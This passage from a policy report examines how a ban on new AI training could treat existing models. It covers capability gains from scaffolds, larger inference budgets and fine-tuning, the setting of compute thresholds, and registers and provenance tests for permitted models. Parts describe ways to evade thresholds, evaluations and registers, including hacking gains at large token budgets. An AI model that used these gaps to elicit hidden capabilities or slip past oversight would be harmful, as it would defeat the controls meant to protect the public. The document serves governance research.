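Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion weights. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise can be consistent with a stable boundary for a given amount of training compute, because developers have been training small models on more and more text. A recent 13-billion-weight model has therefore usually been trained with far more compute than an early one. This is another reason to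 doubt that a limit on size alone would stay effective.

If the boundary were stable, officials enforcing a ban could use an exempted model's compute to estimate roughly the best performance people were likely to get from it. On mathematics, that estimate would soon be out of date, although among the newly tested models the boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute. Some of the rise must also come from better new base models, which a ban on training could prevent. Only new post-training of old base models bears directly on grandfathering, so the overall trend may overstate the problem.

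The boundary could also understate how capable models can be made. The scores come from a standard test procedure, which doesn't measure what custom scaffolding could add. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole curve. The boundary is set so that one model in 50 exceeds it, and a person seeking to misuse a model needs only one of those. None of the six benchmarks tests hacking or weapons design.

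### Scaffolds written by stronger models

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds, the software around a model, for weaker models whose weights stayed fixed. Each strong model received 195 sample questions with answers and revised its scaffold until it judged the scaffold good enough. The researchers then tested the weaker model with its scaffold on 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. They ran the experiment 72 times, mostly with the closed model GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model.

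GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% across the four benchmarks on its own and 76% with an automatically designed scaffold. Every run with one of these scaffolds beat the unaided model, and many also beat the unaided GPT-5.4, a stronger model that scored 62%. The best run reached 91%, slightly below the 94% achieved with a scaffold that people had designed for this type of question.

Much of this improvement came from ordinary code rather than from GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions without consulting the model, and in another run, which scored 88%, it answered practically all of them. The builders had written programs to exploit regular patterns in the questions. Scores stayed lower on questions that were harder to answer this way, such as those about what one character thinks a second thinks a third believes. The programs are useful for this benchmark, but they are little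 evidence that the small model can now handle an unfamiliar problem.

The result still matters for a ban because someone could use a powerful hosted model to write a scaffold for an old open-weight model, then keep using the scaffold after the hosted model became unavailable. A stronger model was not essential for building scaffolds, since GPT-5.4-mini's average rose to between 66% and 71% with scaffolds it had built for itself.

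Models that were better to begin with improved less. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76% unaided and averaged 87% with a scaffold, but nearly all of the increase came from the one benchmark on which it had been weak. On the benchmarks where it already did well, the extra rules often hurt its performance. The scaffold made Gemini worse in nine of the 20 combinations of five builders and four benchmarks.

Both target models were closed, and Qian and colleagues tested only one kind of reasoning. They included gpt-oss-120b for comparison but didn't build a scaffold for it.

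### Larger inference budgets

An easier way to get more out of fixed weights is to let the model work for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports tests in which closed models were given far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. When a model's notes grew too long, the software replaced them with a summary. Models could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. The table shows the average improvement from the usual token budget to the larger one.

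| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

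The improvements on the software tests were tiny partly because the budgets were already large and less than doubled. HealthBench is stronger evidence of a limit, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath average combines very different results from different models and is based on only 12 problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points in the half of attempts where the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. A person with a hard question usually has nobody to confirm a correct guess. Even the lower figure may overstate the improvement, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct.

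Hacking is different, since an attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the 32-step attack on the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A hacking test with a smaller token budget would therefore have underestimated most of these models.

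Such budgets are within reach of private holders. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active weights, fifty million tokens take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fifth of the compute that s1's fine-tuning could have used, although long contexts add to this. The attempt would take much longer than five minutes on 16 H100s because a model has to generate its tokens in order, but a private holder can wait.

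Older models gained less from the extra budget. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest models tested, stopped improving earlier than their successors generally did. On the simulated network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its abilities. If open-weight models behave the same way, giving an old exempted model more time will help only up to a point.

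### What scaffolds add that training cannot copy

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) found that fine-tuning often can't build a scaffold's benefits into the weights, at least for a model of the same size. If it could, the limits on fine-tuning might also limit scaffolding in the long run.

Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, in a scaffold for competition mathematics. The model attempted each problem independently in separate calls, then combined those attempts into new solutions in later calls. It solved about 31% of the problems on its own and 43.6% with 85 calls in the scaffold. They then fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of the scaffold's successful runs, hoping it would learn to do all this in one pass. Its score levelled off at about 36%. Training more of its weights barely helped,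 but a version with 4 billion weights closed the gap.

A route-finding problem shows why a model might fail to copy its own scaffold. Suppose a model can answer only whether a road directly connects two towns. A simple program can work out whether any route connects town A to town B by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a list of the towns reached. With N towns, the program needs at most N² calls. Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers, allowed only a short chain of reasoning, can't solve every such problem in one pass. The proof assumes that the complexity class NL is not contained in TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

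"Short" here means that the reasoning's length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Longer reasoning can overcome the limit. In an experiment with 20-step arithmetic, a small model that had learned to write out 19 or all 20 steps matched the version with a scaffold. Simple scaffolds were easier to absorb than elaborate ones.

So even a regulator who fine-tunes a model thoroughly before testing it could miss abilities that appear only with a scaffold, meaning software that calls the model many times. The finding is somewhat reassuring about distillation, because a small student model may be unable to learn everything a scaffolded teacher does, but anyone can still run the scaffold itself.

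Scaffolding didn't help every small model so readily. Gai and colleagues also tested scaffolds on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights trained specifically to prove hard theorems. Scaffolds that called the model up to seven times didn't clearly improve its results, but one that called it about 40 times did.

### Which models gain most, and on what

These experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether weak or strong models benefit more. Qian and colleagues' scaffolds helped the weaker model most, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made better use of large budgets. Davidson and colleagues had already noticed that step-by-step prompting usually helps bigger models more. The likely explanation is that the scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* did much of the reasoning, so the model needed little skill. A larger budget leaves all the reasoning to the model, and a weak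 model soon runs out of useful things to try. If so, an exempted model would gain most on tasks that somebody has already analysed and partly turned into code.

It is also unclear how far separate gains add up. Davidson and colleagues report that careful cleaning of training data improved results on mathematics benchmarks as much as increasing compute more than 67 times, or more than 2,000 times when combined with taking the most common of many answers. In later work, budget forcing added only two AIME problems to the seven that s1 had gained from fine-tuning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training small open-weight models by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length improves accuracy within the limit but reduces the benefit of thinking for longer. Multiplying the gains from several papers to set a safety margin would therefore exaggerate what one model could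 do.

Missing knowledge looks like the firmest limit, because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and several of DeepSeek's distilled models, and found that having them reason for longer was not yet effective on tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge. This is consistent with the stable boundary on MMLU-Pro and the small gains on GPQA from hundreds of thousands of extra examples.

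An older model can still look up facts it doesn't know. Toolformer got its advantage over GPT-3 partly from a search engine, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching a model to browse the web improved results on one question-answering test as much as increasing compute more than 13-fold. Missing knowledge therefore limits a model most when it works offline. Search helps less with practical skills that people rarely write down, which may partly explain why fine-tuned gpt-oss still trailed human experts on laboratory problems.

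On this evidence, improvements seem more likely to carry over to hacking than to biological weapons. Hacking resembles the mathematics and coding tasks on which models have gained most, because a model can make many attempts and there is usually a clear sign of success. Biology depends more on knowledge and on laboratory work that computing cannot replace. The distinction is tentative, since Wallace and colleagues also briefly tried scaffolding for hacking and found that it helped very little.

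Z.ai credits post-training alone for GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. This supports the concern about hacking, since GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. But Z.ai has the staff and computers of a large developer and hasn't said how much compute the work took, so it is hard to tell whether a private group with 16 chips could have done the same.

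## How a threshold could be set and later lowered

An exemption threshold has to allow for the improvements that those experiments found. If lawmakers set it exactly where models become dangerous, someone with a better fine-tuning method can make an exempt model dangerous. They therefore have to set it some way below that point, and they need a procedure for changing it when their first guess turns out to be wrong.

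### Compute, size, tests and dates

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available measure for identifying AI models that regulators should examine. It correlates with ability and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that supplies the chips can confirm it. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute generally makes a model worse.

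But they want regulators to use it only as a first filter. They reason that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be. A company that crossed a compute threshold might have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would help decide which safety measures it needed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, it similarly starts by checking whether contaminants have passed a set concentration, and only then carries out a fuller assessment.

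Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against compute thresholds in the same year. She called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted and wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes existing regulations inaccurately.

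This disagreement hardly matters for a purge. An order to delete a model is about as final as a legal consequence can be, so compute alone should not trigger it, even on Heim and Koessler's reasoning. They make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced companies, but a purge would bind everyone who had a copy.

Later work has mostly supported Hooker's view. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the existing threshold rules it compares base duties on training compute and none on inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use an unusual amount of compute to run one. People who have downloaded a model's weights can try all four.

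The number of weights is the obvious alternative to compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Heim and Koessler, and some other researchers, prefer compute because officials can monitor it more easily. That is true during training, but once a model is released, its size is usually easier to check. Size also gives officials a rough idea of who can run the model at home, though it is a poor guide to ability.

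A release date is simpler still, since hosting sites usually record when a file appeared. But the date is almost no help in judging how dangerous a model is, so it is useful mainly alongside another measure.

| Measure | What an official needs | Typical mistake with released models | Effect of better training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | developer's records, or an estimate | keeps efficient models and removes wasteful ones | new models under the line get stronger |
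| Parameters or memory | the file | treats well-trained and badly trained models alike | new models under the line get stronger |
| Tested capability | the file, chips and skilled testers | keeps models whose abilities testers failed to elicit | stronger new models should fail the test |
| Release date | proof of when the file appeared | keeps the strongest old models | none, because new models don't qualify |

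The compute line's mistake can be large, as with Llama 3.1 405B, which a purge at 10²⁵ FLOP would delete while sparing stronger models.

### Testing a model that already exists

MIRI's drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much compute goes into them. Scher and colleagues say they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a new system's capabilities before it is trained. Heim and Koessler leave capability tests out of the first filter for a similar reason: it has to work early in a model's lifecycle.

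Neither reason applies to a model that is already on Hugging Face, because evaluators can download and test it instead of relying on a prediction. If lawmakers apply a training ban's compute threshold to released models, they are using a substitute for information they could now collect directly.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects tests as the main trigger on different grounds, because tests for dangerous abilities can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has foreseen. This objection applies to old models too, though perhaps less strongly, because users of a popular model have already tried far more things with it than any evaluator could.

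The larger problem is elicitation, since a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. With open weights, a failed test becomes less reassuring over time, because anyone can try again with a better method. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

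Outsiders sometimes find better methods. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a technique for combining many attempts at an answer. With it, an open-weight model with four billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An evaluator who had tested the small model without this technique would have greatly underestimated its capabilities.

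Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that testers can find the most a model could ever do. They suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. A legislature could turn that into a legal standard. For example, testers might have 16 H100s, six months and every published method, and the model would stay legal if they could not get it to do anything on a set list. The result would still go out of date, but everyone would know which assumptions it rested on.

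Some holders of a model have resources that ordinary testers cannot reproduce. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a government that combines a model with classified information, such as undisclosed software flaws. Few organisations have such material, so what they could do with the model is a weak reason to take it away from everyone else.

The law must also cover models that nobody has tested. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe, but the developer of an old open-weight model may have closed or lost interest. A compute threshold is useful here in the limited role that Heim and Koessler give it, as a first filter. Models below a low threshold could be presumed legal, while hosting sites could suspend downloads of models above it until testers had examined them. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions if officials can lift them later. The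 EU AI Act already lets providers argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP does not pose a systemic risk.

### Leaving a margin for later enhancement

Suppose that models without any enhancement become dangerous once their training compute reaches D. Suppose also that later fine-tuning and scaffolding can be worth up to g times as much training compute. An exempt model trained with C operations could then come to perform like an unenhanced model trained with g × C. It stays below the danger level only if

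g × C < D, or C < D/g.

The exemption threshold must therefore be at or below D/g. Heim and Koessler, relying partly on the review by Davidson and colleagues, estimate that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold can be at most 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a g of 5, or 5 × 10²³ FLOP for a g of 20. The table also includes a g of 1,000 because Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which specialised data improved results by that much.

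| Danger begins at (D) | Line if g = 5 | Line if g = 20 | Line if g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | 10²¹ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

With D at 10²⁵, a g of 5 would remove DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b but keep Llama 3.1 8B. A g of 20 would also remove Llama 3.1 8B but keep SmolLM3. A g of 1,000 would remove all four.

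Adding fine-tuning compute to a model's recorded total would not have the same effect. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest case Heim and Koessler know of used about 14% as much compute for fine-tuning as for pre-training. The recorded total would therefore rise by about a seventh at most, while the model might perform as if the total were 5 or 20 times as large.

The formula depends on two numbers, and nobody knows one of them, D. The compute thresholds in the treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews range from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's proposal, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in one from the campaign group PauseAI. Part of this ten-thousandfold spread arises because the proposals attach different rules to their thresholds, but much of it reflects uncertainty about where danger begins. A tenfold error in D moves the exemption line further than changing the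 other number from 5 to 20 does.

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP might already show warning signs of some dangerous abilities. They considered it very cautious to regulate models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is even lower, and crossing it would trigger deletion, whereas they had notification and testing in mind.

D is also unlikely to be a single number, because each kind of harm has its own D and its own g. For example, hacking might become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP, with enhancement worth a factor of 20, while biology becomes dangerous at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with enhancement worth only a factor of 2. The threshold would then need to be 5 × 10²³ for hacking and 2 × 10²⁴ for biology. Lawmakers would have to use the lower figure, even though unenhanced models become dangerous in biology first. These numbers are invented, but they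 show why g has to be measured on the dangerous task itself. If a legislature used the largest gain ever measured on any benchmark, it would ban nearly every model, and that gain might only reflect better instruction following.

The value of g also depends on the starting model. Goemans and colleagues expect simple aids to help less as models improve, but think that complex systems, with several agents and many tools, may help strong models more than weak ones. They also discuss the opposing view that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which fits that view. If that view is right, small exempt models have a low g for the most dangerous tasks, and a general factor of 20 would be too strict for them.

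The right margin also depends on how officials estimate D. If they base it on models that already have good fine-tuning and scaffolding, dividing by the full g counts the same improvements twice. For example, if enhancement could be worth a factor of 20 in total and testers have already achieved a factor of 10, the remaining margin is only 2. Real gains don't multiply so neatly, but there is still a strong reason to test thoroughly, because lawmakers don't have to guess at improvements that testers have already found.

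### Better training methods and new models

Enhancement makes an existing model more capable. Algorithmic progress lets developers train a new model to the same ability with less compute, by using better designs, data and training methods. It doesn't change files that people have already downloaded. But if the exemption covers an open class, such as all models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, increasingly capable new models will qualify as algorithms improve.

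Researchers disagree widely about the speed, partly because they measure different things. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied how much compute models needed to predict text equally well. Researchers at Epoch AI later arrived at a factor of about 6 per year by comparing models' scores on many benchmarks. Aaron Scher, one of the MIRI drafters, has separately estimated a factor of 16 to 60 per year for "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers can match a score that someone else has already reached.

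If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a new training run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches an old run of 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

| Yearly factor | What it measures | Years for 10²⁴ to match an old 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | compute to predict text equally well | 2.1 |
| 6 | compute to reach the same benchmark performance | 1.3 |
| 16 | compute to catch up with an earlier model, low estimate | 0.8 |
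| 60 | compute to catch up with an earlier model, high estimate | 0.6 |

The higher figures probably overstate what would happen under a ban. Developers catch up partly by distilling stronger models, and a ban would stop even stronger ones from appearing. Benchmark scores also improve when developers train for the benchmarks. Because these scores include the effect of post-training, multiplying one of these rates by the full g would count some of the same gains twice. The lowest figure avoids most of these problems, but it measures text prediction, which is further from the capabilities a government would worry about.

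An open class therefore needs a line that keeps falling. After t years it has to lie at or below

D / (g × rᵗ).

With D at 10²⁵ and g at 20, the line falls as follows.

| Years into the ban | Line if r = 3 | Line if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²³ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²² |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²¹ |

At the faster rate, the threshold drops below 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, in a little over two years. After three years, it would forbid a training run that 16 H100s could finish in less than two days at full speed. Scher and colleagues recognise the same problem with hardware. At 3 times a year, the largest cluster that a government could safely leave unmonitored would shrink over three years from 16 H100s to less than one, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could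 monitor those computers and think it would be undesirable to try.

A closed list of old models doesn't have this problem. The models on it don't change, and better training methods matter only when someone applies them to those models through fine-tuning or distillation. The threshold for old models therefore has to fall only when g rises. This is a good reason to combine any compute threshold with a release date, so that the law can treat a 2025 model and a new one of the same size differently.

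Scher and colleagues at MIRI set their limit on new training at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. That buffer lasts one year if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, or about seven months if it improves sixfold.

Their main answer is to restrict the research itself. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so governments could keep track of many of these people. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. A secret discovery would then be hard to use in a large declared run. If these rules slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.3, it would take nearly nine years instead of two before a new run could match an earlier one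 ten times its size.

Nobody has tested whether a research ban could achieve that, and Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue even under a ban. Developers could still use methods that were public before it. A sudden advance could also sharply reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside current machine learning might need far less compute.

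The ban would probably restrain g less than r. The commentary on MIRI's agreement recommends that the restrictions cover algorithms for running models as well as training them. But someone who improves a prompt or a tool loop for an old model doesn't need a large cluster or an employer, so officials would have little to inspect.

### Ways to move the line

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, then lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. With a fixed timetable, nobody needs to win a political argument each time the cap falls, and developers can see years ahead what they will be allowed to train.

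The timetable makes much less sense for models that already exist. If the threshold in the table above also applied to them and fell by a factor of 3 each year, SmolLM3 would become illegal after about ten months, even if nobody had changed it or found a new use for it. A falling limit on training and a separate possession threshold that falls more slowly would avoid this.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel meet regularly and lower the compute threshold when a developer reached a given level of performance with less compute than anyone had needed before. If a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP matched one that had needed 10²⁵, the panel might cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level. The panel would compare models on a broad set of ability tests and allow a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This method measures algorithmic progress directly,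 so it suits an open class. For old models, the panel would have to track something else, such as the best score anyone has obtained from a fixed set of exempt models.

Proposals differ on how often to hold reviews. MIRI's agreement provides for a conference every three years, and its technical body could change the training thresholds between conferences. MIRI concedes in its commentary that three years may be too long. Algorithmic progress of 3× or 6× a year would compound to 27× or 216× over that time. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least annually, and Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

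The thirty-day emergency power over restricted research covers these thresholds too. In the MIRI draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the council can keep the lower threshold after the thirty days if members fail to reach consensus within 24 hours. In MIRI's later draft agreement, the United States or China can end it alone at that point with a veto. A temporary cut suits an order to stop hosting or running a model, but it suits an order to delete one badly, because people who obeyed on the first day would already have lost their copies when the order lapsed on the thirtieth.

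Re-testing is the most direct way to discover that g has risen. The commentary on MIRI's agreement gives the example of a new prompting method that makes an old AI perform much better on some critical measure. But the article provides for tests only on models that developers create through declared training or post-training, so an unmodified old model would fall outside it. Governments that adopted the agreement could extend the article to exempt models with little extra work.

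Officials also need to know when to test again. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public leaderboards, code-sharing sites and research papers for new techniques, then reassessing models already in use. They think forecasts are more promising for larger inference budgets, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, than for scaffolds. Retesting might be triggered by any published method that greatly improves one exempt model's performance on a task related to hacking or weapons. Testers could then try the method first on the strongest exempt models, since those are closest to the threshold.

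There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler mention evidence that the models above it pose little risk, and the growing burden as smaller organisations become able to train models of a given size. Society may also get better at defending itself, for example by fixing flaws in its software. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. A ban on new training would stop that growth, but the later it begins, the more models governments will have to classify. Raising the threshold doesn't help with this if the additional models are dangerous.

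### When the exemption expires and when the ban expires

A sunset clause can apply to the exemption or to the ban. If the exemption expires, models that people have been using lawfully become illegal, whereas if the ban expires, developers may train and release new ones. If lawmakers write only that "this Act" ends on a certain date, the ban expires, whether or not they intended that.

Whether the exemption or the ban expires matters most when governments can't agree. Suppose the United States and China must both approve a renewal. Either country could force a purge of old models by refusing to renew an expiring exemption, or restart large-scale training by refusing to renew an expiring ban. A safety-minded drafter would therefore put an expiry date on the exemption and none on the ban. MIRI's two drafts do only the latter, since both have unlimited duration but neither puts an end date on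 people's freedom to run old models.

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions when conditions improve rather than on a set date. They suggest waiting until researchers have had years of success at making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, and until strong controls on misuse are in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The argument against an open-ended ban is that governments may keep it out of habit after the danger has passed. Regular reviews guard against this less strongly than an expiry date would, but the restrictions stay in place if a review is missed.

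An automatic expiry date for the exemption works only if officials have the capacity to handle renewals. An agency with thousands of models to reassess by the same date would probably renew all the exemptions without review, or let those for harmless models lapse. Staggering the dates, with the strongest models first, would spread the work. The agency could also let the exemption lapse in steps, first for downloads from hosting sites, then for commercial use, and later for private possession.

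### How much certainty to give holders

A hospital that builds a records system around an exempt model needs to know that it can keep the model for several years. Under a fixed timetable, the hospital knows when it must switch, but the date may have little to do with danger. Re-testing tracks the danger more closely but gives the hospital almost no warning. Rules that change every couple of months would suit a company planning its next training run much better than the hospital.

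Lawmakers could promise that an exempt model will stay legal for a minimum period, say three years, unless a test finds a specific danger. If a test did find one, downloads and large-scale use would stop immediately, and ordinary holders would get a few months to replace the model. A drawback of this delay is that it gives people time to make hidden copies. But most people who want a hidden copy would have made one already, and a business with no time to replace a model is more likely to ignore the order.

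One argument for starting with a low threshold is that officials can raise it later more easily than they can recover copies of a released model. Heim and Koessler prefer precautions that officials can undo, which also supports starting low.

This argument is weaker for models that have already spread widely. Starting with a low threshold would not recover the private copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people had downloaded millions of times before any ban. It would mainly prevent further downloads and keep the model out of large data centres, and a suspension can do that while the model is being tested. An immediate deletion order adds little protection and deprives law-abiding users of a model that may turn out to be harmless. The case for caution is stronger for a model released shortly before the ban, because fewer copies exist and people have had little time to learn what it can do.

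## Registers of permitted models and licences to keep larger ones

Lawmakers who find every threshold too crude can instead list the models people may keep. Each entry has to identify a model well enough for someone to check a file against it. Checking is easy for an exact copy but much harder for altered versions, which many people use. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), about 21% of downloads from Hugging Face went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with further pre-training and 4% to compressed ones.

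### One registered model and its altered copies

A cryptographic fingerprint is usually called a hash. SHA-256, a common method, has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. An ordinary computer can compute the hash of SmolLM3's 6 GB of weights in under a minute.

The drawback is that a hash identifies a file rather than a model. The table shows what would happen if SmolLM3 were on the register and people made common changes to it.

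| Change to SmolLM3 | Does the hash still match? | What an official could check |
|---|---|---|
| New file name | yes | nothing more |
| New file format, same weights | no | the weights, read in a fixed order |
| Compression to four bits per weight | no | whether repeating the compression gives the same file |
| Added weights in a separate file | yes, for the original file | the added file |
| Fine-tuning of the original weights | no | similarity to the original weights |
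| Merging with another model | no | similarity to both parents |
| Distillation into a new model | no | training records |

Under a strict register, every version marked "no" would be illegal until somebody listed it. Officials could list compressed versions easily if uploaders stated the software and settings they had used, because repeating the conversion should usually produce the same hash. But labelling is currently poor. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has no single label for compressed models, so researchers have to search names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

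Added weights cause the opposite problem. People often fine-tune a model by training a small separate file, called an adapter, and loading it with the original. The original file's hash still matches the register, even though the model behaves differently. The law would have to state whether a permission covers only the listed file or also anything the holder loads with it.

Lawmakers have to choose whether to examine each version with altered weights, exempt them all or forbid them all. The number of these versions largely rules out examining each one.

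### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories (each a model's page and files) in August 2023, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), which described the site as a possible "chokepoint" for AI policy. By July 2026 it hosted 2.9 million, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). These totals include image and speech models as well as language models.

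*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the most detailed study of how the models are related. It covers 1.86 million models and counts 191,072 recorded links between a parent and a fine-tuned version. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. One family of 147 models began with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 13 compressed versions and five fine-tuned versions as direct descendants. The other 128 models descended from two of those five.

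If a register listed only IBM's original model, 146 models derived from it would be illegal. Exempting all descendants would permit models several generations removed from any that officials had tested.

Popular families are much larger. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day. If officials spent an hour on each new model, keeping up with Qwen alone would take about 34 full-time staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives. The two counts came out in the same week, so they probably differ in what they include, and a law would need its own definition of a derivative.

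Recorded links also miss many derivatives. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but doesn't require them to or check what they enter, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models have no documented parent. A law could require uploaders to name the parent, but officials would still need a way to check their answers.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Testers who have both files can compare the weights directly, using a test from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Training begins from random weights, which leaves the units in each layer in an arbitrary order. If two developers train models separately, the 57th unit in one will resemble the 57th unit in the other only by chance. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally keeps them in the same order. The test pairs each unit with the most similar one in the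 other model, then calculates a p-value, the probability that the paired units' positions would match so well if the models had been trained separately.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had gone through further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget. That is more than the one-third share in the European guidelines, but the researchers could still tell from the weights where Llemma came from. A second version of the test gives less exact probabilities but also works on models with different designs. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in a smaller model.

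Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, have built a tool that speeds up such comparisons. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical model's weights, takes about two minutes and needs no specialised chips. At that speed, 100 computers could process all 2.9 million repositories in about 40 days, if every file were in a format the tool could read. In a test on models whose makers had documented their origins, it found the right parent for all 13 scored models and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated ones. It reached no firm match for two other models in the test, whose structure or file format it couldn't fully handle.

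The tool can also estimate which models were combined to make a merged model, and in what proportions. For one merge of three models, it recovered the published proportions to within about one percentage point, though testers had to supply a list of possible parents. Such estimates would help if a ban covered any model with a prohibited parent.

It has more trouble distinguishing compression from light fine-tuning, because both can change the weights by about the same amount. In the test, it labelled a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 as a compressed copy. A register that allowed compression but banned fine-tuning would rely on this distinction.

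If a suspect model runs on somebody else's server, testers may be able to see only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect and its possible parents the same random prompts, count how often they produce the same next token, and check whether the agreement is significantly higher than with unrelated control models. Across two collections totalling more than 600 models, the largest with 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its matches were correct. But when it used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than one in ten of its matches in the more varied collection were correct.

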